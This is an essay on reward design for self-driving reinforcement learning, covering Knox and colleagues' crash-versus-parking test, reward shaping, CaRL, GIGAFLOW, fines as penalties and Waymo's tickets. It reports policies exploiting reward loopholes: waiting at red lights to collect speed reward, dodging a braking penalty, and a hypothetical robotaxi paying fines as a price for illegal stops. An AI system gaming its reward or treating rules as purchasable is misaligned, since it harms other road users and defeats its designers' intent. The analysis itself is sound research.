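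The survey covers rewards published by about 2021, but two from 2026 fail the same test. Neither paper includes the calculation, which is simple arithmetic on the published numbers. The "fast" reward in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* gives a car up to 3 points a second, in proportion to its speed as a share of the speed limit, and deducts 50 for a collision. The test route is about 1.54 km long, judging by the average speeds and driving times. If the limit were 50 km/h, a car that crashed halfway would have earned about 166 points for speed, leaving 116 after the penalty. A parked car earns nothing for speed and loses 10 points for each second it stands still without a reason. The paper doesn't state the speed limits, but even if parking cost nothing, the crash would score higher under any limit below about 166 km/h. (This ignores the terms for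 following distance and time-to-collision, which would normally change the result by much less than the gap.)

Chen and colleagues' reward function gives a similar result. A car that drives perfectly for 100 steps earns at least 185 points for lane position and speed, and still has at least 85 if it then hits a pedestrian. A car that stays parked in the centre of its lane earns about 40 points over 50 steps, then loses 50 for making no progress, and finishes with about −10.

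Good results in simulation don't rule out failing the test. The fast policy had no collisions in 25 test drives, but those drives total less than 40 km, which is far too short to distinguish a car that crashes every 100 km from one that crashes every million km.

### Eight checks and the habit of tuning

The comparison between crashing and parking is part of a list of eight checks that Knox and colleagues recommend for any driving reward. They look for these problems:

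1. Unsafe reward shaping: the reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no proof or good argument that this is harmless.
2. Wrong order: people agree that one drive is better than another, and the reward ranks them the other way round.
3. Wrong risk tolerance: the indifference point allows more crashes than people would accept.
4. Learnable loopholes: trained policies show bad behaviour that the reward encourages.
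5. Missing attributes: the reward omits something that matters, such as the passenger's comfort.
6. Redundant attributes: two terms count the same outcome, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both include damage to the car.
7. Trial-and-error design: the designer adjusted the reward until the agent drove well.
8. Incomplete description: the paper omits the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a drive.

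A reward that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, while the last three are warnings. (In the 2021 version, Knox and colleagues treated missing attributes as a warning too.)

The eighth check matters because the conditions that end a drive, which the reward formula doesn't show, can reverse what the reward encourages. In the reward of Chen and colleagues, a centred car receives 1.2 points per step however slowly it moves. If the drive ended at the destination, a car that took twice as long would receive this bonus for twice as many steps, so driving slowly could earn a higher total reward. The researchers avoid this by giving the car a new destination each time it arrives, until it commits a serious violation or runs out of steps.

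Designers usually set the weights by trial and error. For eight of the surveyed papers, researchers described their design process to Knox and colleagues. In every case they had trained an agent, watched what it did, adjusted the reward and repeated this until they were satisfied. Both 2026 papers also report choosing their values by experiment. In the passenger-directed system, the researchers first penalised the car for failing to brake within a fixed distance of a red light or an occupied crossing. With a long distance the car stopped too early, and with a shorter one it learned to get past the light without incurring the penalty. They eventually placed an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line, so that the policy could treat a red light like the back of a queue.

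Such tuning can fix obvious faults, but the resulting weights suit the learning algorithm, traffic and amount of training that the designer used. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial versions, giving it time to find behaviour that nobody saw during tuning. They accept trial and error for adjusting a separate shaping reward, and for correcting the main reward when a designer realises she misunderstood what good driving involves. However, watching an agent drive is a poor way to choose a collision weight, because a few hundred simulated trips are too few to distinguish a tolerable crash rate from an intolerable one. The weight needs another basis, and one proposal is to express every term in money.

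### Why designers keep penalties low

Raising these lenient penalties can prevent the policy from learning to drive. At the start of training, it steers almost at random and crashes on nearly every trip. With C at 10 million, an attempt to drive returns about −10 million, while standing still returns 0, so the learning algorithm correctly makes driving less likely. A stationary car gathers no experience of driving, so the policy may never improve enough to make driving worthwhile.

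Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) keep the collision penalty in *CaRL* small for this reason. Other designers penalise standing still, as both 2026 rewards above do. This gets the car moving, but it also lowers the score for parking, so the car can crash even more often before parking scores higher than driving.

Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can get a policy stuck early in training, but they don't think this justifies a small one. As the policy improves, a penalty that suited it early on becomes too weak, and the definition of a good drive shouldn't depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the collision weight in steps from a low value to its true one.

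A large penalty creates another problem once the policy has become good, because the crashes that would teach it to be safer are now rare. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who later proposed RSS, made this argument in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016). It concerns the variance of the return G, which measures how widely G scatters around its average and equals the average of G² minus the square of the average of G.

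Scale the rewards so that every trip without a crash has a return between −1 and 1, and let a trip with a crash have a return of −r. If a crash happens with probability p, then:

- The average of G² is at least p·r², because the crashes alone contribute that much.
- The average of G is no further from zero than p·r + (1 − p).

Subtracting the square of the second quantity from the first gives

Var(G) ≥ p·r² − (p·r + 1 − p)²

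For the penalty to influence the policy, the expected penalty p·r must be comparable to the ordinary rewards, so r must be about 1/p. The first term is then about 1/p and the squared term stays below 4, so the variance grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. If a designer wants crashes to be ten times rarer and sets the penalty to match, the variance becomes about ten times larger.

With the 10 km trips from before, one crash per million kilometres means a crash probability of 1 in 100,000 per trip, and a penalty of 10 million. The variance per trip is about

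(10,000,000)² × 1/100,000 = 1,000,000,000

The square root of this, the standard deviation, is about 31,600 points, compared with 100 points for a completed trip.

Suppose the learning algorithm adjusts the policy after every 1,000 trips. In 99% of these batches no car crashes, and the average return is 100, which gives no sign of the risk. In nearly all the rest, one car crashes and the average return drops to about −9,900. The algorithm then treats everything the policy did in that batch as very bad, including the 999 trips that went well. Estimating the average return to within about 10 points would take 10 million trips, or 100 million kilometres of driving, and the estimate would be out of date as soon as the policy changed.

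This argument concerns learning from the returns of sampled trips, and it doesn't show that 10 million is the wrong value for a crash. A designer can stage dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic, or score near misses as well as crashes, so that the policy can get useful feedback without a collision. She can also remove safety from the sum and make it a hard limit, as Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors went on to propose.

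### Reward shaping and the best policy

Reward shaping is a more common response to scarce feedback. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the lane centre, overtake, avoid changing lanes, keep away from other vehicles or steer straight ahead. Each of these habits is reasonable but sometimes wrong. Suppose a reward function subtracts 5 points for a lane change and 1,000 for a crash. If the car is approaching a parked van whose door might open, changing lanes raises the expected return only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 1 in 200. If it would lower the chance by only 1 in 300, the best policy under this reward is to stay in the lane.

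A penalty on fuel use differs from a penalty on lane changes because, as Knox and colleagues explain, people really do want to save fuel. The fuel penalty may also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but if the weights are right, giving up a little of one thing people want for more of another makes the drive better overall. Nobody wants fewer lane changes for their own sake, so a policy that gives up safety to avoid them gains nothing of value.

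Eight of the ten papers studied closely used shaping, but only two acknowledged it, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the reward for what the designers wanted. One of those two, the racing-game paper, reported that its cars took poor lines through bends, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Shaping can be hard to spot as the cause of such behaviour because it often speeds up learning while lowering the best result the policy can reach.

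Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for every state of the car and its surroundings, with higher values for more promising states. When the car moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting (γ = 1), the shaping rewards over a drive are Φ₁ − Φ₀, then Φ₂ − Φ₁, then Φ₃ − Φ₂, and so on. In the sum, everything cancels except the last potential minus the first. If the potential is zero whenever a drive ends, the total is −Φ₀, which depends only on where the drive began. Every policy gets the same total from the same starting point, so the policy that was best without shaping is still the best with it. With discounting, the terms cancel in the same way. Ng and his co-authors also proved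 that no other form of shaping based on such moves between states can guarantee this in every environment.

In lane-centring, for example, suppose a car moves one metre off-centre to pass a cyclist, stays there for 40 steps and moves back. With an ordinary penalty of one point per metre per step, the car loses about 40 points, so the policy learns to squeeze past the cyclist or wait behind. If Φ is instead minus the distance from the lane centre in metres, the car loses one point when it moves out, loses nothing while it stays out and regains the point when it moves back. The policy still gets immediate feedback about steering, but the detour causes no net loss of points.

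The condition that the potential is zero at the end matters for progress rewards. In the 10 km example, a car that crashes halfway keeps its 50 points for progress. If progress were instead treated as potential-based shaping for an arrival reward of 100, the car would lose those 50 points when it crashed, leaving a return of −C. A guaranteed crash would then score lower than parking for any positive C. C would still have to be large enough, because with C = 1 one completed trip would offset 100 crashes.

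The theorem applies to the best possible policy. It doesn't guarantee faster learning, and the choice of potential can still affect a partly trained policy. None of the eight papers that use shaping discussed this kind of guarantee.

### Training on route completion alone

Jaeger and colleagues asked whether a driving policy needs these hints. They started from Roach, a widely used driving agent for CARLA, whose reward compares the car's position, heading and speed with those prescribed by hand-written rules. The comparison gives feedback at every step, but when the rules are wrong, the policy learns to copy their mistakes.

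It also created a loophole, because the desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward without risking a collision. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly, and some policies learned to wait through the green and collect the reward for the next red. Most stopped doing this with more training, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights, in one example from 4 metres per second to 3, and sped up again after passing them.

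The reward used by Chen and colleagues may create a similar incentive. A car stopped correctly at a red light earns at least 2.7 points per step from its lane position and the stopping bonus, while a car driving perfectly earns 2.25 if it passes one waypoint per step. The researchers don't report any cars staying at lights longer than necessary, and their 50-step limit on standing still would restrict this.

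CaRL, the replacement that Jaeger and colleagues designed, has a single source of points, which is the percentage of the route completed:

reward per step = percentage completed in this step × soft penalty factors − T

Each soft penalty factor is 1 while the car complies and falls below 1 while it breaks a minor rule. For example, if speeding had a factor of 0.5, a speeding car would earn half the usual points for its progress. Collisions, red-light violations and other major infractions end the drive, so the car loses whatever it could still have earned. T is an extra deduction when the drive ends, set at 1 for collisions and red-light violations and 0 for everything else.

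Because the soft penalties multiply the progress, they can reduce it to zero but can't make it negative. Early in training, an agent that drives badly therefore loses at most one point compared with one that doesn't move, which removes most of the incentive to stay parked. But the indifference point is very weak. A car that crashes halfway has a return of about 49 and a parked car has 0, so CaRL fails the test that seven of the nine older rewards failed. Parking has the higher return only if the car crashes within the first 1% of the route.

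CaRL discourages crashes through the loss of future progress, which varies along the route. Without discounting, a crash loses the agent 91 points when the car has covered 10% of the route and only 6 when it has covered 95%. Running a red light loses the same number of points as hitting someone at the same place. Discounting somewhat reduces the variation along the route. With CaRL's discount factor of 0.99, progress 300 steps ahead keeps about 5% of its value, so for most of the route the loss from a crash depends mainly on the next few hundred steps.

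The researchers trained policies with both rewards and tested them on 36 CARLA routes of 1 to 2 km, with dangerous situations staged along the way. They also varied the mini-batch size, the number of time steps the algorithm averages over for each adjustment. Larger mini-batches make it practical to run many simulators in parallel. The table gives the average driving score out of 100 over five training runs.

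| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (many shaped terms) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

The hints helped when mini-batches were small, but with large ones the Roach policy got stuck on many routes without driving, because a stationary car already scored well for position and heading. The CaRL policy could not earn points this way, and its score rose by 17. The researchers then increased the training data from 10 million time steps to 300 million and the mini-batch size to 16,384, which raised the score of a slightly modified version from 31 to 64.

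The final CaRL model scored 64 and the original Roach scored 22, but most of that gap can't be attributed to the reward alone, because CaRL also had 30 times as much training data, better settings for the learning algorithm and a wider view of the road. The fairest comparison of the rewards, with each at its better mini-batch size, is 38 for the simple reward against 34 for the shaped one. The stronger evidence for the simple reward is that it kept working as training grew, while the shaped reward failed at the first increase. PDM-Lite, a hand-written planner, scored higher than both models at 73, though it had information about the staged situations that the other systems lacked.

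CaRL also relies partly on hints. Its soft penalties include comfort and time-to-collision, which is a proxy for danger rather than an outcome. On nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, every test lasts 15 seconds even if the car has already finished its route. The researchers therefore added a constant bonus for every step survived, which the car receives even when parked.

*MTA-RL* gives some evidence in favour of shaping. Chen and colleagues removed the rule term from their reward and relied on the large one-off penalties instead. In one of three test towns, the car completed 83% of its routes with the term and 74% without it, and it drove more than twice as far between violations with the term. In the other two towns the gains were small and well within the variation between runs. Training was short, at 2 million steps with mini-batches of 256, and shaping also helped at that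 scale in the CaRL experiments. Chen and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, which Jaeger and colleagues had warned might struggle with a reward as sparse as theirs. The two studies suggest that shaping helps most when experience is scarce and can hinder training when experience is plentiful.

### Training with many sets of weights

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weighted sum but gives each simulated road user its own random weights. Its system, GIGAFLOW, rewards cars for reaching goals and for staying centred in their lane and aligned with it. It penalises collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and harsh acceleration or jerk. A single neural network controls every road user and takes that road user's weights as an input. Some of the resulting drivers are cautious, others are likely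 to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. When the network controls one road user, it doesn't receive the weights or destinations of the others, so it has to learn to cope with all these kinds of driver.

The researchers trained the policy on randomly distorted versions of eight maps, with up to 150 road users on each. One machine with eight graphics processors simulated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days. Over that distance, even a policy that crashed once per million kilometres would have crashed about 1,600 times, which makes the rarity of crashes less of a problem. The researchers also discarded up to 80% of the time steps, keeping those where the outcome differed most from the network's prediction, so ordinary straight-line driving took up less of the training.

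The policy beat the previous best results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator built on recordings from Waymo's cars) without further training. It averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short drives, but the researchers examined each one and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed most of the rest to simulated cars swerving into the policy's car, or to drives that began with vehicles or pedestrians overlapping.

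These results show that a policy can drive well after training with a lane-centring term. They are weaker evidence against removing shaping than they first appear, because the term had no fixed weight. The network learned to drive with both strong and weak lane preferences, and a designer can turn the preference down after training. Varying the collision weight may also help with the parked-car problem, because drivers with low collision penalties keep moving and their experience trains the same network that controls the cautious drivers. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

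*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares self-play policies trained without varied weights, some on a simple reward with terms for reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and others on a complex reward that adds comfort and lane alignment. After up to 100 billion training steps, the policies still coped less well with cars driven by a standard car-following formula than with cars like those they had trained with. The gap was larger with the complex reward. The paper credits GIGAFLOW's varied weights with closing this gap, but notes that the designer must then choose the range of weights instead of shaping the reward.

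Training with varied weights also takes many samples. Jaeger and colleagues report that a larger version of CaRL, trained on 1 billion samples, scored 93.1 on a nuPlan test where GIGAFLOW, trained on 1 trillion, scored 93.8. The two used similar amounts of computation in total, because GIGAFLOW's simulator is much faster and GIGAFLOW counts every road user's experience as a separate sample. The difference in sample count would matter more for policies that learn from camera images, which are slow to simulate.

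Human driving data can supply some of the guidance that designers otherwise put into shaping terms. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of tests in which a car-following formula controlled the other cars. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 16.8%. Training on 1,000 maps without any human data helped more, reducing the rate to 5.8%.

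Someone still has to choose one set of weights for a GIGAFLOW-style policy to drive with. Sisask and colleagues, who trained their Tartu policies in a similar way, confirmed that different weights produce the intended range of driving styles. The indifference test therefore applies to the chosen weights just as it does to a fixed reward.

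## Fines as a measure of the harm of breaking a rule

The weights in most driving rewards have no unit, so a designer can't check a collision penalty of 0.75 or a red-light penalty of 100 against anything outside the simulator. Fines seem to avoid this problem. Lawmakers have already set fines for most traffic offences, the amounts are public, and they are in money, which makes them easy to compare with the value of a passenger's time or the cost of fuel.

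### A reward in dollars

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the whole reward in a currency. The reward for a drive would be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, including people outside the car. With every term in dollars, the designer can add the terms up without choosing weights. Researchers have used monetary rewards to train agents for stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had done so for driving.

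Many outcomes of driving have no market price, so the designer would have to estimate what people would pay for them. Government economists already do this for deaths. The value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. Knox and colleagues cite the 2020 figure of $11.6 million. At the current value, cutting a person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $142. If 100,000 people each paid $142 for that reduction, they would spend $14.2 million and prevent one death on average. The department also publishes values for travel time, and its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* provides for injuries to be valued in a comparable way.

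Rewards based on these figures are much stricter than those designers choose by feel. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, saving a minute is worth about 33 cents. A manoeuvre that saves a minute is then worthwhile only if it adds less than about a 1-in-43-million chance of killing someone. In the earlier example, where a minute was worth one point and a crash lost 1,000, saving a minute would justify almost a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash. Most crashes aren't fatal, but that explains only part of the difference.

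The currency reward still has limits. The value of a statistical life suits small risks spread over many people, not a crash that will almost certainly kill a particular pedestrian. Adding up everyone's gains and losses also lets a passenger's saved minutes offset a danger to a cyclist who gets nothing from the trip. The indifference point, at which driving and staying parked score equally, is also still lenient. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 more than it costs, that point is one death per 710,000 trips, or 7.1 million km, which is many times the death rate on American roads. As with other rewards, though, the trained policy may drive much more safely than that.

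Obeying the law is harder to express in dollars. Knox and colleagues consider using the penalties a driver incurs, but they have several doubts. Penalties come in different units, including money, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes time in prison, with no obvious way to convert between them. They also leave out costs to other people, such as police work. A designer who adds those costs separately may count the same harm twice, once under the law and once under collisions. Someone would also have to encode each region's driving laws and penalties.

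### Why fines don't match harm

Even if a designer solved all these problems, a fine would be a poor estimate of harm. A robotaxi, for example, could drop its passenger at a bus stop instead of driving round the block to a legal space. If the illegal stop saves time and fuel worth $3 and carries a 1% chance of a $115 ticket, the expected fine is $1.15, so stopping raises the expected return by $1.85. The car would keep making such stops until the chance of a ticket reached 3/115, or about 2.6%.

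Someone driving their own car can't know whether any one such stop will bring a ticket, but a large fleet makes enough of them that tickets become a predictable running cost. Over 100,000 stops, the fleet gains $300,000 and gets about 1,000 tickets, which cost it $115,000.

The expected fine doesn't depend on how many people the car delays. If a bus with 36 passengers waits behind the car for 30 seconds, the passengers lose a total of 18 minutes, worth $6 at $20 an hour, so the stop costs other people twice what it saves. The same stop at three in the morning, with no bus due, may harm nobody. The table shows what the car would do in each case under three possible penalties.

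| | Bus waiting behind | Empty street at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stop | $3 | $3 |
| Harm to others | $6 | $0 |
| Better choice overall | Drive on | Stop |
| Choice with the expected fine ($1.15) | Stop | Stop |
| Choice with the full fine ($115) | Drive on | Drive on |
| Choice with a penalty equal to the harm | Drive on | Stop |

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker models people as weighing what they gain from an offence against the punishment and their chance of receiving it. In the simplest version of the model, if officers catch one offender in a hundred, the fine must be a hundred times the harm for offenders to bear its full cost on average. For the delayed bus, the fine would be $600.

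A designer therefore can't take the harm of an offence directly from a fine schedule. She would have to multiply each fine by the chance of being caught, which varies by street, hour and offence, and the result would be right only if lawmakers had set the fine with that chance in mind. Including the chance of being caught in the reward would be worse, because if the simulator had cameras and parking officers in realistic places, the policy could learn to obey the law only near them.

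Lawmakers also set fines for drivers who can lose their licences. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles says that traffic violations used to go on the individual driver's licence. Someone who keeps running red lights can lose the right to drive, even if they can easily afford the fines. A reward function that includes only the fine omits this part of the punishment.

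Fine schedules don't rank offences by danger either. *Waymo's robotaxis rack up 600 parking tickets* describes a $96 ticket for a driverless car parked during street-cleaning hours. Running a red light is far more dangerous, but until July 2026 California police couldn't ticket a driverless car for it, because only a human driver could be cited for a moving violation. A reward function that copied those fines would have deducted 96 points for parking during street cleaning and nothing for running a red light.

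### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions*, the legal economist Robert Cooter (1984) distinguished a price, which people pay to do something the law permits, from a sanction, which is a penalty imposed for doing something the law forbids. A parking meter charges a price, but a ticket for stopping at a bus stop is a sanction, even if it costs the same as a day's parking.

Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, which summarises Cooter's argument, says that a sanction, unlike a price, makes a person's costs jump at the line between permitted and forbidden behaviour. Most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so it may matter more that lawmakers choose the right standard than the right penalty. This seems true of most drivers, who stop at red lights without calculating anything. It also helps explain why the size of a fine carries so little information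 about harm. Lawmakers can set fines approximately because much of the compliance comes from the prohibition itself, but an optimiser receives only the amount of the fine, without the prohibition.

A designer can imitate the jump in penalty at the point of violation by giving a yes-or-no violation score a large weight. An optimiser will still break the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty.

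Some legal theorists think that certain rights should not be for sale at an official price. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) distinguish property rules, under which nobody may take what you own without your consent, from liability rules, under which they may take it if they pay a value set by a court or legislature. Criminal penalties have to exceed the value of stolen goods, because thieves who only had to pay that value could turn every property rule into a liability rule. A pedestrian's priority on a crossing works like a property rule, because a driver can't buy it by offering to pay for her delay. A reward function that subtracts a fixed penalty when the car fails to yield turns her priority into a liability rule, but without compensating her.

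People sometimes start to treat a sanction as a price too. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks, they only counted late parents. For the next twelve weeks, six centres charged a fine of 10 shekels per child when parents came more than ten minutes late, and the other four had no fine. At the centres with the fine, lateness rose to about twice its earlier level and stayed high after the fine ended.

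*Is a Fine Still a Price?* describes Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation that the fine turned the extra childcare into a commodity and crowded out the parents' earlier reasons for being punctual. Living Economics points to details that would have strengthened this effect. The fine was the same however late a parent was, it appeared on the monthly bill with the ordinary charges, and there was little shame in being late because few people knew who had been.

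The experiment tested one small fine in ten centres, so it doesn't show that fines generally backfire. A larger fine might have worked. When a French city later began fining late parents at its municipal day-care centres, lateness fell. That fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The city justified it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, and could exclude a child as a last resort.

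The Haifa effect, in which a fine leads to more violations, can't occur inside a reward function. A policy has no sense of duty that a fine could replace, and raising the penalty for a violation never gives a perfectly optimised policy a reason to commit more violations. The effect could occur among the people who run the cars, if they come to see tickets as the price of using the kerb.

### When paying to break a rule makes sense

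Economists who favour pricing reasonably reply that if the penalty equals the harm, the car breaks the rule only when the benefit exceeds the harm, and people are better off overall than under strict obedience. In the table, only the penalty equal to the harm leads to the better choice in both cases. Living Economics notes that pricing is particularly efficient when the burden of complying differs a lot from one person to another. Walking from the next legal space is easy for a commuter but may be very hard for a passenger on crutches, and a flat ban treats them alike.

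A simulator can also record every violation, so the designer can set the penalty equal to the harm without raising it to make up for offenders who go undetected. This looks practical for kerb stops, because she can estimate how many people the car delays and what their time is worth. But she would then be basing the penalty on her own estimate of the harm, not on the fine schedule.

Penalties based on harm work less well for red lights. Crossing an empty junction causes almost no immediate harm, so a car would run the light whenever its sensors found the junction clear. Other road users rely on the light because they expect everyone to obey it, and it's hard to estimate how much each crossing weakens that expectation. Mistakes in the penalty also matter more for a fleet than for one driver, because if the designer sets it at half the true harm, every car with that policy will commit the same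 unjustified violations.

A distinction by the legal scholar Alex Raskolnikov helps to separate these cases. He sets apart acts that are inefficient by their nature from those that can sometimes be worth their cost. De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts Rent Seeking and the Limits of the Legal System*, suggests that this may improve on Cooter's scheme, because it classifies acts by what they are and not by the best penalty for them. By this test, a designer could reasonably put a price on stopping at a bus stop. Making a pedestrian jump back from a crossing to save five seconds is never worth it, so she would do better to rule it out with a constraint. (Some methods of training under constraints use prices internally, as Lagrange multipliers, but the algorithm adjusts them to make the policy meet the limit.)

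### Parking tickets for robotaxis

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, pays many parking fines. San Francisco's transport agency recorded 4,178 tickets for the company's cars in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Those fines came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. In 2024 the cars received 589 of the 1.2 million tickets the city issued, according to heise online's *Waymo*.

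The most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was parking in stands, which are spaces reserved for buses and other specific vehicles. Others included obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) attributes the rise to the growth of the fleet, but this explains only part of it:

| | Tickets | Approximate fleet | Tickets per car per year |
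|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 300 | 2 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 800 | 5 |
| 2026, to 19 July | 4,131 | 1,200 | 6 |

The two later fleet figures cover the whole Bay Area, so tickets per car working in the city may have risen faster than this. Each car may also be making more trips. Tickets per drop-off would be a fairer measure than tickets per car, but the reports don't include it.

Waymo says that it pays its tickets "like any other driver", that it is working with the city's transport agency on the problem, and that its software continues to learn from every mile. Phil Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, told reporters that the cost of a ticket is nothing to the company. The flyingpenguin blog post *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites* (2026) treats the fines as rent of $1.96 per car per day, less than any garage near Fisherman's Wharf would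 charge.

None of these reports contains evidence that Waymo's software weighs fines against convenience. Three locations account for almost 15% of the tickets (1,234), which suggests that the cars repeatedly park in the same illegal spots. A reward function that gave tickets only a small penalty could produce this pattern, but so could a map that wrongly marks those kerbs as legal, or a planner with no term for parking rules.

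Fines could also give a company a financial reason to change how its cars drive, even if the software doesn't include them. At the 2026 rate, the tickets cost Waymo less than $1 million a year. That is probably too little to make engineers fix a badly chosen drop-off point first, although the tickets alone don't show how the company sets its priorities.

### California's notices of noncompliance

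In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. There was no driver to cite, so they reported the error to the company. California had passed a law in 2024 to deal with such cases, but the regulations implementing it did not take effect until 1 July 2026.

An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), citing sections 227.68 and 228.42 of the state's regulations, requires the manufacturer to send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thinks the car put people at risk and asks for a priority review. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

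*Vehicle Code section 38752*, as published by Public.Law, mentions no fine. A notice doesn't create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. The pressure on the manufacturer comes from the DMV's power over its operations. Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that the department may restrict, suspend or revoke a manufacturer's operating permit if it can't correct the behaviour. The department can also limit where the fleet drives and how fast.

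In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, the engineering professor Ahmed Banafa argues that ticketing will force companies to do better, while State Senator Dave Cortese doubts that it will dramatically change how they operate in the short term. In Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026), Koopman thinks the effect depends on how regulators use the information. He says a fine of a few hundred dollars matters little to a large company, but a record of violations would let the DMV act on patterns.

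On 11 November 2026 the DMV took away part of Waymo's permit by barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of the company's cars had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic the next day. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incident, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The news reports don't connect the order with any notices of noncompliance.

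This kind of sanction would be hard to turn into a penalty weight. The department acted because the incursions kept happening. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. The same mistake therefore counted for more in November than it would have in spring, whereas a reward function normally scores one car's drive without knowledge of the fleet's history. Waymo also can't pay to get its cars back on the freeway. The restriction stays until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, so it is much more like a constraint than a fine.

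## Constraints and ranked rules

Penalties allow a car to break a rule once the gain is large enough. Constraints and ranked rules restrict this in different ways. The difference shows when a stopped delivery van blocks the whole lane and the only way round it crosses a solid centre line into the oncoming lane.

German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but makes an exception when something blocks the lane, as Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*. *DriveJudge* (2026), which examines vision-language models as judges of driving, labels a similar move around a stopped truck as reasonable, even across a double yellow line, but labels staying in the oncoming lane too long as unreasonable.

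### Four treatments of a blocked lane

Suppose finishing the trip earns 60 points, minus one for each second of delay, down to a minimum of zero. The van will be there all day, so a car that waits behind it earns nothing. If the penalty for crossing the line is 20 points, the car crosses immediately when the road is empty, because it earns 40 points instead of none. If the penalty is above 60, the car stays behind the van.

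Suppose an oncoming car will take eight seconds to pass. If the agent waits, it loses 8 points. If it pulls out and crashes, it loses 1,000 points and misses the 60 for finishing. It therefore pulls out whenever it estimates the chance of a crash at less than 8 in 1,060, or about 1 in 130.

An absolute ban on crossing rightly keeps the car behind the van while the oncoming car passes, but it also keeps the car there afterwards for no good reason. A designer could add the German exception to the ban, but she would then have to define a blocked lane. If her definition covers any stationary vehicle ahead, the car may overtake a queue at a red light.

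A limit on average violations might allow the car to cross the center line once per 100 trips. If a van blocks the lane on one trip in 50, the car can cross the line to pass half of the vans. Each crossing counts the same whether or not anyone is coming, so the designer needs a separate limit on the average number of crashes.

With ranked rules, she could rank avoiding collisions first, then getting past the blockage, then staying on the correct side of the road, and finally saving time. The car crosses immediately if the road is empty and waits eight seconds first if another car is coming. But if she ranks staying on the correct side above getting past the blockage, the car never crosses.

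| Method | Empty road | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty of 20 | Crosses | Pulls out at once if the crash risk is below about 1 in 130, otherwise waits and then crosses |
| Absolute ban | Stays behind the van | Stays behind the van |
| Average limit | Crosses at about half of the vans | May pull out at once, if the average crash rate stays within its limit |
| Ranked rules | Crosses | Waits, then crosses |

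### Limits on average violations

Reinforcement learning usually models driving as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states of the car and its surroundings, the available actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit:

maximise E[G] subject to E[C₁] ≤ d₁, …, E[C_k] ≤ d_k

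Here E[G] is the expected return, each C is the total of one cost over a drive, and each d is the limit on the average of that total. In the van example, C is the number of times the car crosses the line and d is 0.01.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to move the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda), which can't be negative:

L = E[G] − λ(E[C] − d)

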